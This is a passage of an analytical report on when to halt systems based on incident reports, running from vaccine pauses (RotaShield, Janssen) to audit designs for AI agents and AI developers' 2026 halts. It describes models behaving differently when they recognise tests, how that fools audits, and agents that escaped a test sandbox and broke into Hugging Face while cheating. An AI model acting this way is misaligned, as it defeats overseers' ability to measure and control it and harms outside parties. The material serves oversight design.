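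Two other sources did not depend on VAERS. Among infants at Kaiser Permanente, a northern California health-care provider, the rate in the week after a dose was 314 per 100,000 per year, compared with 45 among infants who had never had the vaccine. In Minnesota, it was 292 in the week after a dose. The two post-dose rates are similar, but Minnesota's is based on three infants and Kaiser's on one. Neither study could establish a significant difference, and Kaiser's estimate of the relative risk ranged from 0.7 to 50. Taken at face value, Minnesota's rate implies about 46 extra cases per million doses, or roughly 140 per million infants who receive all three doses.

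In mid-July CDC recommended postponing the vaccine until at least November. It expected more data within months. The rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country (CDC 1999), so a dose given in November instead of August would still come before most of the winter's infections. Some infants would lose protection, since one who started in November wouldn't finish the three doses until around March, but this was a small part of the vaccine's total benefit. To justify the pause, CDC only had to believe that the risk of vaccinating in August outweighed the small benefit of not waiting, not that RotaShield did more harm than good over a whole childhood.

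The investigation could proceed without a pause. The study reported in *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* (Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues, 2001) began in 19 states on 27 May, after only nine reports, while vaccination continued. At the earlier pace of vaccination and Minnesota's rate, doses given in the seven weeks between the start of the study and the pause would have caused about a dozen cases, and doses from mid-July to November would have caused about 27 more. Preventing those later cases was the main benefit of the pause. The pause was a sound decision given what CDC knew in July, and would have been sound even if the studies had later cleared the vaccine.

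In October the committee concluded that the vaccine increased the risk of intussusception in the first week or two after a dose, and withdrew its recommendation. *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance (2001)* later matched VAERS reports with cases from two studies and estimated that VAERS had captured 47% of cases. The estimate was based on 84 cases, nearly all from the months before the July count, so about 39 of them had been reported. VAERS had only 15 reports from the entire country on 7 July, so many more must have arrived after the publicity. A reporting fraction measured after an alarm can therefore be far too high for the reports that led to the alarm. An analyst who applied 47% to the July count would have estimated about 23 cases within a week of a dose, only eight more than expected by chance.

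### Was withdrawing RotaShield right?

The CDC first estimated that the vaccine caused one case of intussusception for every 2,500 to 5,000 infants. Murphy and colleagues put it at one in 4,670 to 9,474. An expert panel at a 2001 workshop, summarised by Peter and Myers, settled on about one in 10,000.

Some researchers thought even this was too high. They compared hospital admissions across states, found little or no overall increase, and suggested the vaccine might only bring forward cases that would have happened anyway. Their first estimate was one extra admission per 66,000 to 302,000 infants. The panel considered the idea unproven, partly because fewer than 13% of infants had received the vaccine, so state totals could easily hide an increase.

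We can roughly estimate the break-even rate from published figures. Peter and Myers report that rotavirus hospitalized one in 77 American children, and that about 0.3% of intussusception cases in rich countries were fatal. CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* gives 20 to 40 rotavirus deaths a year. If the vaccine prevented 80% of severe disease, the balance per million vaccinated infants would be as follows.

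| | Prevented by the vaccine | Caused by the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays for rotavirus | about 10,400 | – |
| Cases of intussusception | – | about 100 |
| Deaths | 4 to 8 | about 0.3 |

The vaccine would cause as many deaths as it prevented if it led to about 1,400 to 2,800 cases of intussusception per million infants. CDC's first and highest estimate was 400 per million. Judged by hospital stays, withdrawal makes sense only if one case of intussusception is worse than about 100 stays for rotavirus, or 26 to 52 at CDC's first estimate. Eight of the 15 infants in the July reports needed surgery, and one lost 18 centimetres of bowel, though all recovered. Parents could reasonably consider such a case ten times as bad as a stay for dehydration, but a hundred times is harder to defend.

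Treating rotavirus with fluids by mouth, instead of vaccinating against it, could change this result. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* explains that the decision rested partly on a perception that such treatment can prevent most severe complications of rotavirus in the United States. If so, the vaccine's advantage was smaller than the table suggests. But to bring the break-even rate for deaths down to 100 per million, better use of fluids would have had to prevent at least 93% of the deaths that the vaccine would have prevented. Rotavirus was still killing 20 to 40 children a year in the United States, even though this treatment was already available.

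Schwartz (2012), drawing on the committee's transcripts and interviews with six former officials and advisers, found that concern for public confidence in vaccination as a whole had also significantly shaped the withdrawal. Lost confidence can be a legitimate harm to weigh. If keeping RotaShield had led many parents to refuse the measles vaccine, more children might have died. But nobody seems to have estimated how many parents would have refused, and without a figure, concern for trust could be used to justify almost any threshold. At the 2001 workshop, two years after the decision, David Salisbury of the UK's health department asked for the break-even rate, the risk of intussusception the United States would have accepted to continue vaccinating.

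The answer would have been different in poorer countries. If one child in 200 dies of rotavirus and a vaccine prevents only half of those deaths, it saves 2,500 lives per million infants. Peter and Myers report that intussusception kills up to 54% of patients in some developing countries. Even at that fatality rate, 100 cases per million would cause 54 deaths. The workshop noted that the risk of intussusception might differ between populations, but it would have to be about 46 times as high, or more than 4,600 cases per million, before the vaccine caused as many deaths as it prevented.

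CDC acknowledged in its notice of the withdrawal that the American decision might not suit countries with more rotavirus. The manufacturer still took the vaccine off the market, which set back efforts to protect children in Africa and Asia, where rotavirus killed about 500,000 a year (Bhan and Green, 2011, *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost*). Schwartz calls such consequences foreseen but unintended. The World Health Organization later handled a similar choice better. According to *Mortality reduction benefits and intussusception risks of rotavirus vaccination*, it dropped the age limits on newer rotavirus vaccines in places where the lives saved by late vaccination far outweighed the risk.

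### The Janssen vaccine: a ten-day pause during a pandemic

In February 2021 the United States authorised Janssen's COVID-19 vaccine, which needed only one dose and could be kept in an ordinary refrigerator. On 13 April the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration recommended pausing its use after six women who had received it developed clots in the veins that drain the brain, along with low counts of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. This combination is called *thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*, or TTS. Similar cases had already followed AstraZeneca's vaccine in Europe, which made the six reports more alarming than they would have been on their own.

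The pause held the number of doses given at about 8 million while reports kept arriving. By 21 April reviewers had confirmed 15 cases, according to *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021). Three of the patients had died and four were still in intensive care. By 25 April the count was 17, and *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Shay, Gee and colleagues, 2021) notes that three of these cases involved clots outside the brain's veins. The count eventually reached 39 among people vaccinated before the pause, so the original six were 15% of the total. An analyst who treated six as final would have underestimated the risk more than sixfold. The 15% is not a reporting fraction, though, because some people fell ill after 13 April and doctors had begun counting other kinds of clot.

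CDC's *Population-Level Risk-Benefit Analysis* compared vaccination with waiting 30 days for a different vaccine. The table gives its figures per million doses. The last column adds a break-even rate based on deaths. That rate assumes that a fifth of TTS patients die, as 3 of the first 15 did.

| Group | TTS cases expected | COVID-19 hospital stays prevented | COVID-19 deaths prevented | Break-even TTS cases |
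|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women 18–49 | 7 | 297 | 6 | 30 |
| Women 50 and over | 1 | 2,454 | 394 | about 2,000 |
| Men 18–49 | 1 | 272 | 6 | 30 |
| Men 50 and over | 0 | 2,821 | 471 | about 2,400 |

Among women under 50, the reported rate was 7.0 overall and 11.8 for those in their thirties, both below the break-even rate of 30. But that margin depended on how many patients died and how much COVID-19 was circulating. If the four patients in intensive care had also died, the break-even rate would have fallen to 13. In a state with little COVID-19, where the vaccine prevented only two deaths per million younger women, the break-even rate was 10, lower than the reported rate for women in their thirties.

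The 30-day wait matters just as much. At the national level of infection, waiting led to about 0.2 deaths per million younger women per day, and the clots caused about 1.4 deaths per million doses. A woman under 50 was therefore better off waiting if she could get another vaccine within a week, or within three weeks in a low-infection state. But many health departments had been using the Janssen vaccine for people who were homeless or unable to leave home, because a second dose would be hard to arrange, and the alternative for these people was often no vaccine.

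### Was the pause worth its cost?

Officials did not have these tables on 13 April, but they knew that COVID-19 was far more dangerous to older people. The vaccine would have had to cause nearly 9,000 cases of TTS among the 4 million already vaccinated for people over 50 to be better off without it. Officials had only six reports from all ages, so a number that high was not a serious possibility. Investigators could not plausibly have found anything in ten days that would have changed the decision for this group, so the pause produced no useful information about it.

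Among women under 50, however, the reported rate was about 3 per million doses if all six women were in that age group, as 13 of the first 15 patients turned out to be. The true rate would reach the break-even rate of 30 per million if VAERS had received only 11% of cases, and the low-infection rate of 10 if it had received 32%. Both percentages are within or close to the range measured for other vaccines, although providers had a legal duty to report serious events after this one. There is good reason to pause when the expected rate is below break-even but the true rate has a real chance of being above it, and more cases are likely to surface within days.

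People had been receiving about 190,000 doses a day, so pausing for everyone for ten days delayed about 1.9 million doses. If everyone affected had waited for this vaccine, CDC's figures imply about 140 extra deaths from COVID-19, nearly all among people over 50. The same doses would have caused about one death from TTS. Many people could get another vaccine instead, so 140 is too high, but even if only one in ten had to wait, the pause would have led to about 14 deaths. A pause limited to women under 50 would have led to about one death, roughly as many as it could have prevented.

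Officials had reasons to include everyone in the pause. In April they couldn't be sure that only younger women were at risk, and 17 of the 54 patients known by August were men. But this uncertainty was a reason to keep watching older people, not a reason to stop vaccinating them, because their break-even rate was so high.

A better argument for the pause is that it made sure doctors quickly heard how to treat TTS. Doctors usually give heparin for clots, but MacNeil and colleagues warn against using it for TTS. However, an urgent notice could have told doctors this while vaccination continued, and CDC sent one on the day the pause began. There is also little sign that the advice saved lives. *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Oliver, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) reports that 13% of TTS patients vaccinated before the pause died, compared with 20% of those vaccinated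 afterwards. There were only five deaths in the first group and three in the second, so the difference could easily be chance.

The remaining argument for the pause is that continuing after several young women had fallen gravely ill might have damaged trust and put people off every COVID-19 vaccine. If continuing had led about 330,000 people over 50 to delay vaccination by a month, it would have caused as many deaths as the highest estimate for the pause. That is not a large number of people in a national campaign, so the argument deserves weight. But a pause can also frighten people. The share willing to take the Janssen vaccine fell from 49% to 19%. Surveys about vaccines in general gave conflicting results. In one, 40% of people said they were more likely to get vaccinated than a month before, while in another about half of unvaccinated people said the pause had made them less likely to.

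Considering only direct harms, the evidence supported pausing the vaccine for younger women and continuing to use it for older people. A pause for everyone was defensible only if officials expected a partial pause to damage trust or be unworkable. The vaccine's return after ten days doesn't show whether the pause was right, since a pause may be justified when it begins even if use later resumes.

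### From resuming to preferring another vaccine

On 23 April the advisory committee voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination for all adults, with a warning about clots in younger women. The four who voted against wanted stronger wording. CDC's model estimated that resuming at half the previous pace would prevent 586 to 1,435 deaths over six months and cause 26 cases of TTS, of which about five would be fatal at the rate seen so far. Resuming clearly fits the break-even rates for older people. For younger women it fits if they faced a wait of more than a week or two, and the committee warned them of the risk but left them to judge this themselves.

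The warning seems to have changed little about who took the vaccine. Women under 50 received 23% of the doses given before the pause and 22% of those given afterward, through the end of August. A restriction by age and sex would have reduced their exposure more reliably. According to MacNeil and colleagues, the reasons against one were that it would complicate the campaign, limit people's choice and fall hardest on those with the least access to other vaccines.

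Uptake also stayed low after the short pause ended, averaging about 47,000 doses a day, a quarter of the earlier pace. Demand was probably falling anyway as more people were already vaccinated, so the pause may not explain the whole drop. But an operator who assumes that people will use a paused system as much as before once it returns may underestimate the harm of pausing it.

In December 2021, after 54 cases of TTS and eight deaths among 14.1 million doses of the Janssen vaccine, the committee voted unanimously to prefer the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna mRNA vaccines, which by then were available almost everywhere. Oliver and colleagues estimated that for every million women under 50, an mRNA vaccine would prevent 4,700 hospital stays over 180 days and cause 2 cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. The Janssen vaccine would prevent 3,729 stays and cause 8 cases of TTS and 5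 of Guillain-Barré syndrome. For every million men under 50, they estimated 13 adverse events with an mRNA vaccine and 9 with Janssen, but the mRNA vaccines' adverse events were usually milder, and those vaccines would prevent about 630 more hospital stays.

The committee still judged the Janssen vaccine better than no vaccine, and allowed it for people who could not take the others. Among women under 50, the reported TTS rate had risen only slightly since April, from 7.0 to 8.0 per million. But for anyone who could choose any of the vaccines, the break-even rate had fallen from about 30 to zero, because the fallback was now better even if the Janssen vaccine caused no clots.

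## Reporting that responds to the threshold, and audits that do not rely on it

Doctors who reported illnesses after a vaccination had little to lose if the vaccine was halted, but the people who file reports at the payment company may lose a good deal if the agent is switched off. The manager who bought it might forfeit a bonus, and the outside firm that built it might lose the contract. If they know how many reports trigger a halt, they have a reason to hold some back, and the reporting fraction then depends on the alarm count.

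### How a lower alarm count can delay a halt

Suppose the company halts the agent at 14 reports per million invoices, and staff report 44.5% of failures. On average, reports reach 14 when the agent fails about 31 times per million. To be more cautious, the company halves the threshold to seven. If staff kept reporting at the same rate, the company would halt the agent at about 16 failures per million. But managers start to discourage reports, and staff now report only 20% of failures. Seven reports then correspond to 35 failures per million, so the agent has to fail more often than before to trigger a halt.

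With no false reports, the failure rate that triggers a halt is proportional to the alarm count divided by the reporting fraction. Lowering the alarm count therefore makes the rule stricter only if the reporting fraction falls by a smaller percentage. In the example, the alarm count falls by 50% and the reporting fraction by 55%, so the rule becomes less strict. If the fraction had fallen only to 30%, the company would have halted at 23 failures per million, which is stricter than before but less strict than it intended.

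The evidence also gets worse. The company's chance of keeping an agent that fails 60 times per million rises from 0.3% under the old rule to 4.6% under the new one, and its chance of halting an agent that fails 15 times per million rises from 0.9% to 3.4%. If the company notices that reports have fallen and lowers the alarm count again, staff may report even less.

To see why a lower count can discourage reports, consider a manager who wonders whether to report one more failure. The report matters to the manager only if it tips the count, which happens when everyone else's reports add up to exactly one less than the alarm count. If the agent fails 20 times per million invoices and others report 44.5% of its failures, the chance of this is 4.8% with an alarm count of 14 and 9.4% with an alarm count of seven. So the manager has about twice as much reason to stay quiet. A manager who cares only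 about money will report if

chance that hiding comes to light × penalty for hiding > chance that the report tips the count × loss from a halt.

If a halt would cost the manager $100,000 and a hidden failure has a 20% chance of being discovered, the penalty has to exceed about $24,000 under the old rule and $47,000 under the new one.

A lower alarm count makes organised concealment harder, though. If the agent would normally produce 20 reports, lowering the alarm count from 14 to seven raises the number that managers must suppress to avoid the alarm from seven to 14, and each suppressed report is another chance to be caught. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger for AI systems. The fall from 44.5% to 20% is invented.

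The company could keep the alarm count secret, but staff would still know that reports lead to halts. Secrecy would also let the company change the threshold after seeing the reports. Lodging the threshold with an outside auditor would prevent that.

Public databases create a similar incentive among companies. *The Agent Incident Registry* notes that vendors with mature disclosure programmes become more visible in its records. A regulator who halted systems based on incident counts from these databases would punish the companies that disclose the most.

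### What Cruise left out

Cruise, the robotaxi company, reported its San Francisco crash of 2 October 2023 on time but did not mention that the car had stopped and then dragged a pedestrian underneath it while trying to pull over. Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate and later published its findings. According to the firm, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the morning after the crash. Staff who briefed officials that day planned to play a 45-second video without explaining it. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud.

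According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise gave the agency the full video on 3 October, but its written reports of 3 and 11 October did not describe what the car did after first stopping. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November, ten days after California had suspended its driverless permits. Cruise initially told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, even less. CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023) describes a phone call on 3 October in which a Cruise employee mentioned only that the car had stopped on impact. The commission asked for video on 5 October and received the full version on 19 October.

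A tally of crashes would have been correct throughout, because it would have included this crash from the first day. But Cruise omitted the dragging, which was the car's own contribution to the harm, so its report described a collision that a human driver had caused and the car could not avoid. A company can therefore report every crash and still mislead a regulator who weights reports by harm or counts only crashes that the system caused. When Cruise reviewed its earlier reports, it added details about the automated system or the incident to four more, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

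It is less clear whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish this, and blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to officials and a fixation on correcting news stories that blamed the Cruise car for the first impact. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients include Cruise and its owner, General Motors. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). That admission deserves more weight than a review by the company's own lawyers, although a company may accept a charge partly to end a case, and handing over the full video on the first day counts against an intent to hide the facts. The case shows that a company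 with its permits at stake can leave the most damaging fact out of a mandatory report, but it can't show how companies respond to an alarm count, because none applied to Cruise.

The fines were small. NHTSA imposed $1.5 million, and the criminal case added $500,000. The commission's penalty was $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) reports was the maximum, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise withheld information. Together the fines come to about $2,200 for each of the 950 cars that, according to Fortune (2024), Cruise recalled. If hiding the dragging could have saved the driverless service, fines this small would hardly have deterred anyone.

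The suspension was a much stronger deterrent. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) based it partly on the failure to disclose the dragging, under a rule that lets it act when a company's conduct makes testing an "unreasonable risk to the public". So the omission helped cause a halt that a full report might have avoided. Suspending a company for concealment can produce a false halt if the cars are safe and only the reporting is bad. But a regulator that discovers concealment has reason to lower its estimate of the reporting fraction, and so to halt after fewer reports.

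Two other parts of the response seem worth copying. Under CPUC's rules, leaving out an essential fact is a violation even without intent, so the commission did not have to determine what Cruise's staff intended. NHTSA required Cruise to report its vehicles and miles by postcode, which supplied the missing denominator for incident rates. Cruise also had to report any benchmarks that would require it to cut back its operations.

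### Duties, immunity and who receives the reports

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, rail and nuclear power. It finds that few try both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because people stop volunteering information that could lead to a fine.

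Aviation separates the two aims. Its confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs the system, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the airlines. NASA strips identifying details from the reports, and with some exceptions the FAA can't use them to punish anyone. Wei and Heim attribute the system's success to these protections and to the industry's involvement in its design.

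A count of two million reports doesn't show what share of incidents people report. A study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that the FAA receives reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Hitting a bird rarely embarrasses the pilot, though, so the share is probably lower for mistakes.

The American rail regulator copied the aviation system, including having NASA run it. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Protection from punishment is therefore not enough if companies see no benefit in taking part. Wei and Heim doubt that the model would transfer easily to AI, where developers compete fiercely and share little, and where there are almost no unions like those that help run some of the FAA's other programmes.

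Immunity also solves only part of the payment company's problem. A manager who can't be punished for a report still loses the bonus if that report pushes the count over the threshold. Removing the reporter's name doesn't help, because the operator must know which agent failed. The manager's incentive to withhold reports disappears only if confidential reports don't count towards a halt, and then the operator needs another way to tell when to halt.

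Legal duties to report avoid this problem in principle, but companies exploit gaps in them. Some American states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies then did not report thefts in which the intruder also took the encryption key. In states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Even a clear duty is hard to enforce if nobody outside the company can discover the failure. A car crash usually has witnesses, but a misdirected payment may appear only in the company's own records.

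Who receives the reports also matters. Wei and Heim note that a regulator may avoid asking for reports that could make it look bad, and that a body without regulatory powers is less tempted to do so. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting with an independent agency that investigates significant incidents. Combining channels makes sense because each reaches people the others miss. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem told the shop or service provider and only 10% told a government agency.

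For the payment company, the best arrangement is probably a narrow duty to report large losses, with a heavy penalty for concealment, and a confidential channel for everything else. Confidential reports would trigger an audit, and the decision to halt would depend on the audit's findings. Managers would still have some reason to stay quiet, since an audit might end badly, but a report alone would no longer be enough to get a sound agent switched off.

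### Random audits

The simplest audit draws invoices at random and checks whether each payment was correct, whether or not anyone complained. If *n* audited tasks contain no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3 ÷ *n*.

Bringing this bound down to 30 per million requires about 100,000 audited invoices without a failure. An agent that fails 60 times per million would pass this audit 0.25% of the time, but one that fails 15 times per million, half the break-even rate, would pass only 22% of the time. To give the better agent a 92% chance of passing while keeping the same protection against a bad one, the audit would have to cover about a million invoices and allow up to 20 failures.

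The operator doesn't need this level of proof to keep the agent running, because the decision depends on the expected failure rate. Even so, small audits are uninformative when failures are rare. If the agent fails on 50 invoices per million, 10,000 audited invoices will contain no failures 61% of the time.

Measuring the reporting fraction this way takes even more work, because only the failures that the audit finds are informative. If staff report 20% of failures, the auditor needs about 100 failures to estimate that figure to within about four percentage points. At 50 failures per million invoices, finding 100 means checking about two million invoices. An operator who can check that many should estimate the failure rate directly.

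A random audit can also remove the reason to hide failures. Suppose auditors check a tenth of all invoices, chosen without regard to reports, and count each unreported failure they find as ten. A manager who hides a failure avoids adding one to the count but takes a 10% chance of adding ten, so hiding does not lower the count on average. The total is also an unbiased estimate of all failures. If staff report 10 of 50 failures, the auditors will on average find 4 of the other 40, and 10 + 4 × 10 = 50. The company can then compare the total directly with break-even. If each hidden failure the auditors found counted as more than ten, hiding would raise the count on average, but the estimate would be too high.

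Auditors can apply the same idea to complaints that someone has already dismissed. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of bugs in software that runs AI models, filtered a large set of bug reports and kept 264. To estimate how many relevant reports the filter had missed, two reviewers checked 600 of the discarded ones and found four that should have been kept. The study estimated from this that the filter had missed about 45 relevant reports, with a 95% interval of 14 to 111, and so had caught about 85% of them. The interval is wide because it rests on only four reports.

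A random audit can easily overlook a small group that suffers most of the harm. In deVadoss's calculations, which use invented rates, an AI system fails on 15% of tasks for a group that makes up 1% of its work, and on 2% of the rest. An audit of 400 random tasks has an 85% chance of certifying that the system fails less than 5% of the time. To judge the small group reliably, an auditor would need to sample about 31,200 tasks at random from all the system's work, but only 312 if they sampled that group separately.

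### Sealed audits of live work

An audit is misleading if the system, or the company running it, can recognise the tasks that auditors will check. An agent that fails 60 times per million invoices but makes 60% fewer mistakes on tasks it recognises as audits will appear to fail 24 times per million, which is below break-even. deVadoss cites research in which language models behaved differently when they inferred that someone was testing them. A company could produce the same effect by having a clerk double-check the sampled invoices.

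deVadoss's Proposition 2 describes a *sealed audit* that prevents this. It has four steps:

1. Before any tasks arrive, the auditor chooses at random which ones to check, for example the 12th, the 407th and so on.
2. The auditor publishes a cryptographic commitment to the list. This works like a sealed envelope, since nobody can read the list yet and the auditor can't change it later.
3. The agent does its ordinary work, and the auditor judges the chosen tasks afterwards.
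4. The auditor reveals the list, and anyone can check it against the commitment.

The agent can't tell which tasks are on the list, so a chosen task is as likely to fail as any other. The share of failures in the audit is therefore an unbiased estimate of the real failure rate. The commitment also stops the auditor from quietly dropping awkward cases.

deVadoss calculates the benefit for an audit of 400 tasks that should certify only systems failing less than 5% of the time. A system that really fails 6% of the time, recognises every audit task and fails 60% less often on those gets a certificate 74% of the time. If it recognises half of them, it gets one 9% of the time, and in a sealed audit 0.2%. Nobody has yet tested the method on a real AI system.

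The proposition assumes that the agent can't observe the auditor's work while it is still making decisions. In the payment company, an auditor who phones a supplier about one invoice could reveal the list, so the calls should wait until the end of the period. The auditor must also be independent, because a company that judges its own sampled payments can call the bad ones correct. Sealing doesn't make failures more frequent, so the audit must still be as large as an ordinary random one.

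### Planting failures and looking where they are likely

If failures are too rare to find in a sample, the auditor can create some. In a *seeded audit*, testers plant failures and count how many are reported. For example, they could have the agent send 50 payments to wrong accounts that the company secretly controls. If staff report ten of them, the estimated reporting fraction is 20%, with a 95% interval of 10% to 34%. That puts the alarm count between 4 and 11. With 500 planted failures and 100 reports, the alarm count would be between 5 and 8.

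Planting failures works however rarely the agent fails, because the testers decide how many to plant. It also tests every step from noticing a failure to filing the report. But the result applies only to failures that resemble the planted ones. Testers who plant obvious mistakes will overestimate the reporting fraction. They will also overestimate it if their colleagues find out that a test is under way, because managers who would suppress a real failure may report one that they suspect is a drill.

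AI developers could use seeded failures to test the people who supervise their agents. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), AI monitors now do most of the review of agents' research work at these companies and pass possible problems to human reviewers. The paper recommends measuring how reliably those reviewers catch problems, and notes that nobody has published such a test.

Auditors can also check suspicious cases at a higher rate, as long as they correct for this in their estimate. Suppose the agent fails on 50 of a million invoices, and a monitor marks 10,000 invoices as suspicious, including 40 of the failures. The auditors check half of the suspicious invoices and a tenth of the others, 104,000 in all. On average they find 20 failures in the first group and one in the second. Each failure found in the first group stands for two and each in the second for ten, so the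 estimate is 20 × 2 + 1 × 10 = 50. A random audit of 104,000 invoices would find only about five failures on average. The typical error of the estimate is about 11 failures with the targeted audit and 21 with the random one.

Auditors also need to check some of the other invoices, even if they look fine. If they checked only suspicious ones, they would estimate 40 failures and miss the other ten. Li and colleagues make this a condition of their method for testing AI agents, in which a language model judges most outputs and people verify some. Every true failure must have some chance of a reliable check, because otherwise nothing would correct for the failures the model misses. In one of their experiments on records of coding agents, this approach needed 896 verified verdicts on average, compared with 3,045 when every output got one. However, it had to examine 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045.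 A language model supplied the verified verdicts in this experiment, so the results show how much checking the method saves but not how well people would do the checking.

### Comparing two incomplete lists

An operator with two separate ways of finding failures can estimate how many failures both have missed. This method, called *capture-recapture*, comes from counting wild animals. Researchers catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

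Suppose users report 20 of the agent's failures, an automatic monitor flags 50, and 10 are on both lists. Users therefore reported 10 of the 50 failures that the monitor found, or 20%. If they report the same share of all failures, their 20 reports stand for 100:

total failures = user reports × monitor flags ÷ failures on both lists = 20 × 50 ÷ 10 = 100.

The two lists together contain 60 different failures, so about 40 are on neither. Chance alone typically puts the estimated total off by about 20. Investigators must also remove false alarms and match the entries correctly. If they miss that two entries describe the same payment, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises.

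The method assumes that a failure on one list is no more likely than any other failure to be on the second. Severity usually breaks this assumption, because users and monitors are both more likely to notice a large loss. Suppose the agent's actual failures break down as follows.

| | True failures | Users report | Monitor flags | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large losses | 20 | 10 | 16 | 8 |
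| Small losses | 170 | 10 | 34 | 2 |
| Total | 190 | 20 | 50 | 10 |

The totals match the example above, so the operator would again estimate 100 failures, although there were 190, and would think that users report 20% of failures when they report about 11%. Calculating large and small losses separately gives 10 × 16 ÷ 8 = 20 and 10 × 34 ÷ 2 = 170, which add up to the correct total of 190. But the second figure depends on two matching failures, and one more match would lower it to 113. Separating by severity also doesn't correct for any other trait that makes a failure easy for both users and monitors to find.

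Strategic reporting biases the estimate in the same direction. If managers report only failures they know the monitor has flagged, all 20 of their reports will be among its 50 flags. The formula then gives 20 × 50 ÷ 20 = 50, as though the monitor had found every failure. To avoid this, the operator should keep the monitor's flags from staff until they have filed their own reports. Staff who see that the monitor has flagged a failure may also not report it, which makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high.

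Software reviewers use the same method to estimate how many defects remain in a piece of work. *Context Engineering* (2026), a guide to working with AI tools, calculates that two independent reviewers who each catch 55% of defects will together catch about 80%. But in the guide's main example, the tool that built a document caught almost none of the false citations and arithmetic errors, while the tool that audited it caught almost all of them. Two lists like these have no overlap to divide by, so the method gives no estimate.

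Users and monitors seem to find different AI failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That percentage covers only known incidents, so it excludes any that both people and monitors missed.

### Choosing a method, and what remains hidden

The best method depends mainly on how rare the failures are. The middle column shows how many randomly chosen tasks would all have to run without a failure to bring the 95% upper bound down to each rate.

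| Failure rate of interest | Clean tasks needed | Most suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Random audit, sealed if the system might recognise it |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | The same |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | Sealed audit that oversamples suspicious cases |
| 30 in a million | 100,000 | The same, with capture-recapture as a check |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | Seeded failures to measure reporting, combined with incident reports |

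Capture-recapture needs enough failures for the two lists to overlap, so it suits busy systems better than new ones. In the last row, seeding supplies only the reporting fraction, so the operator still needs several million tasks before incident reports can give a useful estimate of the failure rate.

All these methods depend on someone recognising a failure. Suppose a supplier pads an invoice by 3% and alters the order to match, and the agent pays it. The auditor compares the two documents, finds that they agree and records a correct payment. If auditors recognise only 60% of failures, an agent that fails 45 times per million will appear to fail 27 times, and the company will keep it running. A larger sample doesn't help, and neither does a second list if the same documents fool users and monitors. Testers can plant padded invoices to measure how many the auditors catch, but only if someone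 has already thought of this kind of fraud.

Some failures go unnoticed at first but are discovered later. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classifies 19 of 36 publicly documented AI incidents as silent, but it could include them only because someone eventually noticed the harm. The payment company should therefore keep the records of its audited invoices, so that when someone discovers a new kind of failure, auditors can recheck the old sample and correct the estimated rate. Other failures may be too diffuse for any company to see in its own records, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* warns.

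## How AI developers and regulators decide on halts in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, both halted some of their own work after AI agents took actions nobody had authorised. Neither company is known to have used anything like an alarm count. They mostly stopped training and internal testing rather than products in use by customers, so they could wait without needing a substitute system. Waiting is expensive for a developer, but it doesn't interrupt work that customers depend on, such as paying invoices.

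### OpenAI's halts from July to October

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the company's account of the worst incident. In July, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, agents escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They were mostly trying to cheat on the test. Customers' data and products were unaffected.

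In response, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It let each part of the work resume once that part met new security rules. Soon afterward, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), early evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI then paused some *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

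| What OpenAI halted | Evidence behind the halt | Stated condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Research use of advanced models with code or internet tools, from July | The Hugging Face break-in | Each piece of work meets new security rules |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks | The break-in and Astra's possible hacking ability | Hardened research systems and wider monitoring |
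| The largest planned training run, still on hold on 26 August | The same | More evidence of aligned behaviour from smaller runs |
| Training and internal use of the most capable models, until 1 October | A research model's limited access to the internet | "Additional safeguards" |

Neither of the August posts gives a failure rate at which OpenAI would halt. The "Critical" level is a threshold for what a model can do, but a model can be very good at hacking and never do it without being asked.

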